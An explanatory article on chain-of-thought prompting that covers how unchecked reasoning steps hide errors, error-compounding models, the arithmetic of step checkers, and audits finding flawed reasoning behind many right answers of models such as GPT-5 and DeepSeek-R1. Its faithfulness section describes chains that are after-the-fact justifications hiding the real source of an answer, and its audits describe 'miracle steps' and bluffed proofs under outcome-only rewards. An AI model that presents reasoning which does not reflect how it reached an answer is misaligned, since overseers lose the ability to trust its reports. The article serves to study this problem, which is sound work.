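# Chain-of-thought prompting and the errors hidden in a single unchecked chain of reasoning

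## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what it leaves unchecked

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called the chain of thought, or chain. A step is any single claim, inference or calculation in the chain that a reader could judge by itself. The technique dates from 2021 and 2022, when it sharply raised scores on arithmetic word problems, and most modern language models now write such steps. A model normally writes the steps and the answer in one continuous pass, with no separate check in between, so a wrong step can go unnoticed. Higher scores can conceal this weakness because a wrong step sometimes comes before a right answer.

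### How a model writes, and why steps help

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set the procedure out formally. Call the prompt w₀, and let F(w) be the token that the model computes from a text w. The model joins that token to the text and starts again from the longer text:

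w₁ = w₀ · F(w₀), w₂ = w₁ · F(w₁), and so on.

The software often draws each token at random from a distribution that the model computes, so one prompt can yield different chains. Each token depends on all the text before it, and the model's earlier output counts as input in the same way as the user's question. The procedure only adds tokens and never changes earlier ones.

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the model has to answer at once, all its working must fit into those layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that without a chain, the network's depth limits how many computations it can perform one after another, and that writing T intermediate steps raises this number to T. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the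 matching theorems. Without a chain, a transformer of modest numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. An idealised transformer whose chain may grow polynomially with the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Theorists believe this class is larger than TC⁰ but have not proved it. The theorems concern what some setting of the network's weights could compute, and they don't guarantee that a trained model writes the right steps.

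Written steps also serve as external memory, according to *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models. The survey describes how some components of the network learn to retrieve interim results from the model's own text and carry them forward. This helps only if the interim results are right. The survey also reports that chains bring large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, with far smaller or negative gains in other fields.

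### From scratchpads to worked examples

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called the written steps a scratchpad. They trained models on texts in which the working came before the result. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad recorded 9 + 7 as a 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 as 8, and then gave the answer, 86. On a test of evaluating polynomials, a large model given four examples in its prompt got 20.1% right with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. Nye and colleagues also hoped that writing out the steps would keep small errors from compounding, because each intermediate state is converted to definite tokens instead of being carried forward as slightly inaccurate numbers inside the network. This does remove numerical drift, but a wrong digit stays in the text and becomes part of the input for later steps.

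Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a prompt instead of training. The prompt contained eight worked examples, each with a question, the steps and the answer, followed by a new question. One new question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

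The main test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the largest models of three families and by Codex, a model for writing code. For the last column, a program redid the arithmetic in the equations each model wrote.

| Model | Answer only | With a chain | With a chain and a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
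| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 58.6 |

PaLM's score narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a specially trained version of GPT-3 that used a separate checker to choose among its solutions. The calculator also serves as a check, but only on arithmetic, and it raised scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Most of the remaining failures were therefore not arithmetic errors.

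Wei and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the method improved the results. When LaMDA printed a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra tokens with no reasoning in them, it solved 6.4% of the problems, about the same as with no chain. When it wrote its steps after the answer, it solved 6.1%. The improvement therefore depended on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer. It also depended on model size. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain than without one, and the small models wrote chains that were fluent but illogical.

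Chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" and raised a GPT-3 model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set. They called the model twice, once to write the steps and once to extract the final answer from them, without checking whether the steps were sound.

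These results all date from 2022 or earlier, and newer models have long overtaken the ones tested. By September 2024, leading models did so well on GSM8K that the test was no longer useful for telling them apart, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

### The first hand check of the steps

A GSM8K score depends only on final answers. Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a right answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one.

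They found that almost all the reasoning behind the right answers was sound. They count two chains that reached the right answer by coincidence in their main text, but only one in their appendix. The rate of false positives, or right answers with invalid reasoning, was therefore 4% or 2%. A sample of 50 is too small to estimate such a rate precisely, and the true figure could have been under 1% or over 10%.

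Wei and colleagues also read the chains leniently, classing five more as having minor imperfections. One of these contains the statement that guests ate 14 pieces of pie, when the problem said that 14 pieces were left over. Another contains the equation 60 − 1/3 = 40. A third puts 8 extra windows in each of two houses that have 4 each, and a fourth multiplies 20 by 10 and gets 2 dollars. In every case the final answer is right and the intended reasoning is clear. A reader who judged each step strictly by itself would reject all four, which would raise the share of flawed chains behind right answers to 10% or 12%.

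The chain that the appendix does count as a coincidence concerns 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. A third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many still sunbathe. The chain calculates that 12 penguins swim and 12 are in the cave, then gives 12 as the answer without subtracting the 24 from 36. The answer is right because the remaining penguins also happen to make up a third.

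One of the 50 wrong answers comes from a chain with the same fault. Kelian has to read two recipes, one with 20 instructions and the other with twice as many. The chain finds 40 instructions for the longer recipe and gives 40 as the answer, without adding the 20. Both chains leave out the last step, but the omission makes the answer wrong only with the numbers in the recipe problem.

Of all the wrong chains, 8% had only arithmetic errors, 16% had a wrong number in otherwise sound reasoning, and 22% were missing just one step. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misread the problem.

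Wei and colleagues attributed the low rate of false positives to the type of question. A problem that asks for a number is hard to get right by luck, and they expected many more lucky answers on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They listed "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths" among the method's limitations. Their figure comes from one weak model on one easy test, and finding the rate for recent models on harder problems requires new audits.

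### What a single pass lacks

A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A single chain of thought has no such check. The model computes each token from the preceding text, so it goes on to step five even if step four is false, and step five then builds partly on step four.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of control. A chain does not by itself ensure that each step follows validly from the last, so an early mistake can spread without triggering any correction. In the survey's scheme, a well-controlled solver can commit to a step, verify it, branch into alternatives, roll back, or abstain at each point, while a plain single pass always commits. The scheme is a way of analysing failures and not an experiment, but it correctly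 identifies what is missing. A model may well be able to recognise a bad step when asked about it, but a single pass does not include that check.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, learned to "recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try a different approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

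The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded its experimental model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but not for the reasoning steps themselves. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its chains grew longer, and it began revising its reasoning within them. In one example, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait" and restarts the derivation from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these reconsiderations.

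The chains of 2022 ran straight from question to answer, whereas a reasoning model can repair some of its errors before anyone sees the result. But nothing requires the model to reread every step. When it does reread one, it is the same network that wrote the step, so the misunderstanding that caused an error can also lead it to accept the error. Any revision is part of the same continuous generation, and nothing outside the model has checked it either. Users may also be unable to check the chain afterwards, since OpenAI chose to show o1's users a summary and hide the raw chain.

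### A hidden error, worked through

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes, "There is a 6 in the numerator and a 6 in the denominator. Strike out both. That leaves 1/4."

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is the right answer because dividing 16 and 64 by 16 gives 1 and 4. But the step is wrong, because a digit is not a factor and striking it out does not always preserve the value of a fraction. The same step turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the correct result is 9/16.

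A little algebra shows how rarely the step works. Take any fraction of this shape, with a digit a before the upper 6 and a digit b after the lower one. Striking out the sixes is harmless only if

(10a + 6) / (60 + b) = a / b, which rearranges to b = 20a / (3a + 2).

There are 81 such fractions with digits from 1 to 9, and the step works for only three of them: 16/64, 26/65 and 66/66.

This is a hidden error, a wrong step that neither the rest of the chain nor the final answer reveals. The chain on 16/64 would pass every comparison with an answer key. A checker who looked only at the middle step and asked whether it is a legitimate operation would reject it on 16/64 as readily as on 36/64.

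### Whether a chain is correct and whether it is faithful

A chain can also mislead because the written steps may not be what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the idea to chains of thought. It treats a chain as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the chain to the answer, and unfaithful when some of that information bypasses the chain.

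A chain can be faithful but incorrect, or correct but unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for detecting unfaithful chains, explains in its instructions to judges that a chain with mistakes can be a truthful record of flawed reasoning, and that a chain without mistakes can be a justification made up after the fact. The fraction 16/64 provides an example of each combination.

| | Faithful: the steps produced the answer | Unfaithful: something else produced the answer |
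|---|---|---|
| **Correct chain** | The chain divides 16 and 64 by 16, and the model gets 1/4 from that division. | The chain divides 16 and 64 by 16, but the model had already taken 1/4 from a hint in the prompt. |
| **Incorrect chain** | The chain strikes out the sixes, and the model gets 1/4 by doing so. | The chain strikes out the sixes, but the model had already taken 1/4 from a hint in the prompt. |

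All four chains end in 1/4, and within each row the written steps are identical. A careful reader can tell a correct chain from an incorrect one, but not a faithful chain from an unfaithful one with the same wording, so researchers who study faithfulness alter the prompt or the chain and check whether the answer changes.

Whether correctness or faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from the chain. A mathematician who needs a valid proof can use a correct chain even if the model reached its conclusion some other way. Someone who wants to predict how the model will handle 36/64 needs a faithful chain. They would learn more from an accurate record of the model striking out the sixes than from a correct division that played no part in producing the answer.

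A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of unfaithfulness with answer correctness and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models.

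## How errors accumulate in a chain, and what a check changes in theory

Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and nothing repairs a wrong step. The chance that the first two steps are both right is p × p, and the chance that t steps contain no error is pᵗ. To find the length at which this chance falls to some level s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms:

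t = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time, and a chain of 69 steps about half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy, but it increases the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time from 69 to 693.

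Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, presented the better-known, pessimistic reading in March 2023 at a debate of the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* LeCun counted tokens instead of steps. If e is the chance that any given token leaves the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In posts reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun repeated the formula and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

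At an error rate of 1% per token, a chain of 69 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, would have an even chance of containing an error. Models now write coherent chains of many thousands of tokens, so either the error rate e is tiny or the formula's assumptions do not hold.

### How well the premises hold

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions the premises: that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that nothing can repair them. LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

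The chance of an error-free chain is the product of each step's chance of being right, given that all earlier steps were right. If that chance is p at every step, the product is pᵗ whatever happens after a first mistake, so the formula does not require full independence. Dependence does affect the steps after a mistake. A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* gave the example of a model that analyses a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen was captured. The model then continues as if the capture had happened, and its moves gradually stop making sense. Sinha and colleagues measured higher error rates after earlier mistakes, though not in models that reason before answering.

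It is harder to establish whether the error rate is constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined data on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. The data covered 170 tasks and came from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. Each task's length was the time a person needs to complete it. A curve with a constant error rate fitted the data about as well as METR's more complex curve. If the rate is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For 99% reliability, the fraction is about 1/70. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a larger gap, with tasks completed 80% of the time four to six times shorter than those completed half the time.

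When the error rate per step appears to fall as chains get longer, it might really be falling, or some problems might be easier than others. If half of all problems have an error rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 5%, a single step succeeds 97.4% of the time on average. If every problem had that average rate, only 7% of 100-step chains would succeed. In the mixture 41% do, nearly all of them on the easy problems. The error rate therefore appears to decline with length, although it is constant within every problem.

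Ord raised this possibility in 2025 but concluded in 2026 that error rates do decline within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, since tasks with constant or even rising error rates can produce the same curve. Zhao instead used repeated runs of the same task. If the error rate is constant, two one-hour runs are together as risky as one two-hour run. The two-hour run is safer if errors become rarer over time and riskier if they become more common.

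In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a declining rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, runs from different batches suggested a rising rate for all five leading models. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer release, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The comparison also treats a long task as a short one carried on for longer. If long tasks are harder per minute, the rate could appear to rise even if it didn't change within a task.

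Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are not equally risky. Most follow almost automatically from grammar and earlier text, and only a few involve a real decision. If k of the n tokens are decisions with error rate a, and the others have a much lower rate b, the chance of a correct text is (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Success then falls much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, provided that k grows more slowly than n and b shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k may even stop growing. But they rely on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, only slower. They describe their model as a synthesis not fitted to data. Counting steps instead of tokens already answers part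 of the objection, since a step usually contains a decision and a longer proof usually has more decisions.

The weakest premise is that nothing repairs an error. In the same forum discussion, the writer Gwern replied that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the chain grows. Another commenter thought that models would stay coherent if they were trained on their own mistakes and the corrections, but that nobody would ever assemble enough of that data. Reinforcement learning has since supplied something close to it, because it trains reasoning models on chains they generated themselves, including the mistakes.

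Miranda proposes a model with two states to capture this. A chain that is on track leaves it with probability e at each step, and a chain that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track then settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.09, it settles at 90%. Even with r = 0.01, the chance is 57% after 100 steps, compared with 37% without repair. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test against real systems. Being on track at the end is also a weaker condition than having every step correct, which is what pᵗ measures, because a chain can end on track with a wrong step left in the middle.

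The damage one error does depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 agent runs on tasks of varying length and reports that success declines geometrically, as pᵗ does. Among the three task types that ran as a stream of steps, success declined most steeply on a cipher task, where a single misapplied edit spoils everything after it. The formula therefore fits chains in which every step depends on the one before better than it fits loosely connected ones.

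### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose a checker must accept each step before the model moves on to the next. A newly written step is wrong with probability e = 1 − p. The checker rejects a share d of wrong steps and, through false alarms, a share f of correct ones. The model rewrites a rejected step until the checker accepts a version.

On any one try, a wrong step gets through with probability e(1 − d) and a sound one with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). The chance that an accepted step is wrong is therefore

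e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to a model with e = 0.01. Where there are two checkers, a step has to pass both.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | False alarms | Error left per step | Success over 100 steps | Drafts per accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1% | 37% | 1 |
| One good checker | 90% | 5% | 0.11% | 90% | 1.06 |
| One with many false alarms | 90% | 50% | 0.20% | 82% | 2.02 |
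| One blind to half the errors | 45% | 5% | 0.58% | 56% | 1.06 |
| Two whose misses are unrelated | 99% | 9.75% | 0.01% | 99% | 1.12 |
| Two blind to the same half | 49.5% | 9.75% | 0.56% | 57% | 1.11 |

A good checker raises success from 37% to 90%, but it requires 6% more drafts plus the work of checking. The check multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the share of wrong steps it rejects and f is the share of correct steps it rejects. It helps only if d is larger than f, so a checker that rejects steps at random adds work without improving accuracy.

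False alarms do less harm than missed errors. When the checker rejects half of all sound steps, the work doubles but success is still 82%. Suppose instead that the checker cannot detect half the errors, perhaps because it is the same model and misreads the problem in the same way. If it catches 90% of the other half, it catches 45% of all errors, and success reaches only 56%. Adding a second checker that misses the same kinds of errors raises success by one percentage point, while one whose misses are unrelated to the first's would remove almost all the remaining errors. Voting among several drafts of a step, the method of a system called MAKER, has a similar limit because it does not expose an error that most of the drafts share.

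Real systems may not meet the conditions behind these figures. The formula assumes that every rewrite has the same, independent chance of error and that every step is equally hard. If the model gets one particular step wrong nine times out of ten, the good checker in the table still lets a wrong version through 49% of the time. The checker's d and f must also stay the same from one try to the next. If the checker always rejects a certain sound step, the rewrites will continue until the model stops trying or a wrong version passes. The checker must also check each step before the model builds on it, because if it finds a fault only at the end, the model may have to redo everything after the faulty step.

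### Why a check on the final answer misses errors

A chain of reasoning can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer, so an answer key won't always reveal the error. For example, a 40-dollar jacket at 25% off costs 30 dollars. A chain may reach 30 through two errors that cancel, such as calculating 25% of 40 as 12 and then 40 − 12 as 30. It may include an error that doesn't affect the answer, such as stating that 25% is one fifth but then correctly multiplying 40 by 0.25 and subtracting the resulting 10 from 40. Or it may arrive at 28, which isn't among the options of 20, 30, 40 and 50, and end with a guess of 30 because that is the closest.

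The basic model gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Let q be the chance that a chain with at least one error still ends in the right answer. The share of right answers that are false positives is then

(1 − pᵗ)q / [pᵗ + (1 − pᵗ)q]

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.99, 37% of 100-step chains contain no errors. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a flawed chain has a probability q of about 0.25 of reaching the right answer by luck, so another 16% of chains are right despite an error. About 30% of right answers then come from flawed chains, and this share rises to 62% at 200 steps. If the answer is a number that is hard to hit by chance, with q = 0.02, the share at 100 steps is only 3%. This fits Wei and colleagues' expectation that lucky answers would be more common on multiple-choice questions. Discarding wrong answers and trying again does not lower the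 share, because a flawed chain with the right answer passes the check just as a sound one does.

### When checking is easier than producing

A checker is worth adding only if it is reliable where the solver is not. People usually expect this because many solutions are easier to recognise than to find, as with a completed Sudoku grid. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the precise example of a logical formula satisfied by exactly one assignment of true and false to its variables. A program can check a proposed assignment by reading through the formula once. Finding the assignment is much harder. By a theorem of Valiant and Vazirani, no fast randomised method works on all such formulas unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most theorists believe they are different.

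The advantage can disappear when the checker has to judge an unfinished solution. Suppose the solver sets one variable per step, in a fixed order, and the checker must reject the first value that departs from the solution. Anyone with such a checker could solve the formula by trying "true" for each variable and switching to "false" whenever the checker rejects it. A formula with 100 variables would take at most 200 queries, so a fast checker would also make solving fast. Balcan and colleagues prove that checking and producing are equally hard in this sense whenever each problem has a single accepted chain and the number of possible steps is small.

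The checker's job is hard here because it must determine whether a step leads to the solution. Determining whether a step follows from the earlier ones is often much easier. But a checker that does only this will also accept a series of true statements that never answers the question, so the solver still needs another test of whether the chain is moving toward the solution.

Even judging whether a step follows can take a lot of work. If a step gives the sum of a thousand numbers, the checker has to add them up again. If the step is that a formula has no solution, there may be no short proof to inspect.

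### How many examples a checker needs

No programmer can write complete rules for checking reasoning written in ordinary language, so developers train checkers on examples. Balcan and colleagues ask how many examples this takes. They start with a set H of candidate checkers and assume one of them is perfect. Each training example is a randomly drawn chain with a label that marks its first faulty step, if it has one. The learner chooses any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

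A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of chains will agree with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding up this risk over all the candidates shows how many examples are enough to keep the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ:

m = (1/ε) × [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)]

With a billion candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, about 2,400 labelled chains suffice. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace ln|H| with a term that grows in proportion to the VC dimension and to the logarithm of the chain's maximum length. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Longer chains therefore need few extra examples. These results cover only the number of examples needed, and finding a candidate that fits every label may take an infeasible amount of computing time. They also assume that the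 labels contain no mistakes.

The guarantee covers only chains from the same source as the training examples. If a solver rewrites its fourth step after the checker rejects it, the new chain no longer comes from that source. Rewriting until something passes in effect selects for errors that the checker misses. So the share d that developers measured on ordinary chains may be too high for the loop of rejecting and rewriting described above.

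Balcan and colleagues therefore also study checkers that, on most problems, reject every faulty chain, no matter how the solver produced it. If each problem has only a few correct chains and the training data include all of them, the number of examples needed still grows only with ln|H|. If the data include one randomly chosen correct chain per problem, the number can grow in proportion to |H|. For a billion candidates, that means billions of examples instead of thousands.

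*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, drops the assumption of a fixed source. The checker faces an arbitrary sequence of chains and learns the correct label after each verdict. If it follows the majority of the candidate rules that have been right so far, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a billion candidates it makes at most 29 mistakes. A checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate does. In the worst case, each false alarm eliminates only one candidate, and the checker makes almost a billion mistakes before it learns the rule. Permitting a single wrong acceptance lowers the worst case to about 45,000 mistakes.

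The 2026 paper also shows how such a checker can help a weak solver. If each step is sound with probability 0.5, a chain of 20 steps is sound about once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker after every step, the solver needs an average of two drafts per step, or 40 in total. With a learned checker, the system answers "I don't know" if no draft passes within a set number of tries. Balcan and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a faulty chain depends on how often the checker accepts faulty steps, while rejecting sound steps mainly leads to more "I don't know" answers.

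The proof requires the checker to train on its own exchanges with the solver. A checker that learns only from a perfect checker's transcripts can accept errors far more often, by a factor that grows with the VC dimension. A perfect checker never raises a false alarm, so its transcripts don't show what the solver writes after one.

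## Audits of the reasoning behind right answers

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind one or two of 50 right answers that a weak model had given to grade-school problems. Researchers who have since audited stronger models on harder problems found flawed reasoning behind anywhere from 16% to more than 90% of the right answers. The figures differ so much partly because the auditors chose different questions and defined flaws differently.

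### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) listed such flaws in detail in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They audited Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, after training it with outcome supervision, which gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the steps.

The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 questions from the AIME and three other collections of mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, first read the solutions and proposed categories of bad reasoning that had led to right answers. Four PhD students then decided which solutions were false positives, and either assigned each of those to a category or described a new kind of flaw. They set aside any solution beyond their expertise.

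| Kind of flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero. The solution is x = 2, so the division does no harm. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Wrong reasoning gives a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | The model sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it is even for every n. |
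| Miracle steps | 21 | The model solves its equation and gets x = −827. The next line gives x = 73, which is right. |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The question asks for the largest possible area, and the largest triangle happens to be equilateral. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The model gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x. |

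In this scheme, striking out the sixes in 16/64 counts as a numerical coincidence. Some flaws are more serious than others. A reader can repair the division by x in one line, and can prove the claim about n² + n by factoring the expression as n(n + 1), a product of two consecutive integers, one of which must be even. A miracle step leaves the reader nothing to repair, because no argument connects the right value to the earlier steps.

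One solution can contain several flaws. A model had to find all pairs of functions f and g, defined on the positive integers, that satisfy a certain equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, and checked it only for n = 1. Then it tried to show that no other pair works and misread f²(n), which here means applying f twice, as n squared.

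Mang and colleagues also tabulated the human verdicts on 403 of this model's right answers, and 152 of those answers (38%) were false positives. When they added solutions from a second model, which they had trained differently, the rate was 14% on MATH500, the easiest of the four collections, and 53% on olympiad problems.

### Leading models on 32 selected questions

Mang and colleagues tested whether leading models of 2025 had the same problem by giving four of them 32 questions, with one attempt at each, and having people read the solutions.

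| Model | Right answers | False positives | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These rates would probably be lower on questions that had not been selected in the same way. The small model had attempted each question 32 times and got it right at least once, but every right answer came from bad reasoning, so these are questions a model can answer correctly without a valid argument. The samples are also small. With 4 false positives in 29 answers, GPT-5's true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%. The o4-mini figure may be too high because that model's very terse solutions made its reasoning hard to judge.

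One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

The answer is one. Claude found the pair by trial, reported that some other values had failed, and declared that there were no more. A proof needs one further idea, which is that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the two numbers are the same. For the three brackets, this gives

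(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) ≥ 2√(2a) × 4√b × 2√(2ab) = 32ab.

The two sides are equal only if 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so a = 1/2 and b = 1 is the only solution. GPT-5 and o4-mini also answered correctly with flawed arguments. GPT-5 overlooked a case where a denominator is zero, and o4-mini made a substitution error.

### Contest problems and inequalities

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, audited solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the solutions alongside the official ones, and different people reviewed each label in three rounds. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

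| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% with sound reasoning, so half of the right answers were false positives. All 13 right answers to IMO problems were false positives. The answer to an olympiad problem can be much easier to find than to prove, for instance when a few small cases reveal a pattern. Guo and colleagues attributed 60% of all the flawed solutions to logical fallacies and 34% to guessing. They write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions were flawed, but in their table this is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, so the flawed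 share is 42.3%.

A model can answer an inequality problem correctly without proving the answer. Suppose it has to find the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. It can try a = b = 1, conclude that C cannot be more than 2, and answer 2. The answer is right, but the trial rules out only larger constants. The model still has to show that 2 works for all positive a and b, which follows because a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², which is never negative.

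Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built the IneqMath test from 200 harder problems of this type, which IMO medallists wrote for it. They told 29 models to solve each problem with rigorous steps. Reading every solution by hand would have taken too long, so they used five model graders. One compared the final answer with the key. The others each looked for one fault: generalising from a few examples, skipping a step, rounding where the argument needs exact values, or miscalculating. A solution had to pass all five.

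| Model | Right answer | Right answer and accepted steps | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini is the best of these models and o3 the worst when only final answers are graded, but the order reverses when the steps are graded too. A limit of 10,000 tokens per solution lowered some models' scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31%, while o1 stayed at 8% even with 40,000 tokens.

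Most of the faults were omissions. Averaged over the models, 85% of solutions skipped a necessary step and 60% generalised from examples, but only 7% contained a miscalculation. The graders' own errors also affect the result. On 80 solutions labelled by people, three of the four step graders matched the human labels at least 91% of the time, but the calculation grader matched them only 71% of the time. Since a solution has to pass every grader, each grader's false alarms can increase the share of sound solutions that fail. If each of the four step graders wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail.

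### Proofs from 2025 to 2026

A proof task has no short answer that a model can reach by luck. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times. Two graders from a team of four experts independently marked each proof out of 7 points using a common scheme, so a perfect total for the six problems was 42.

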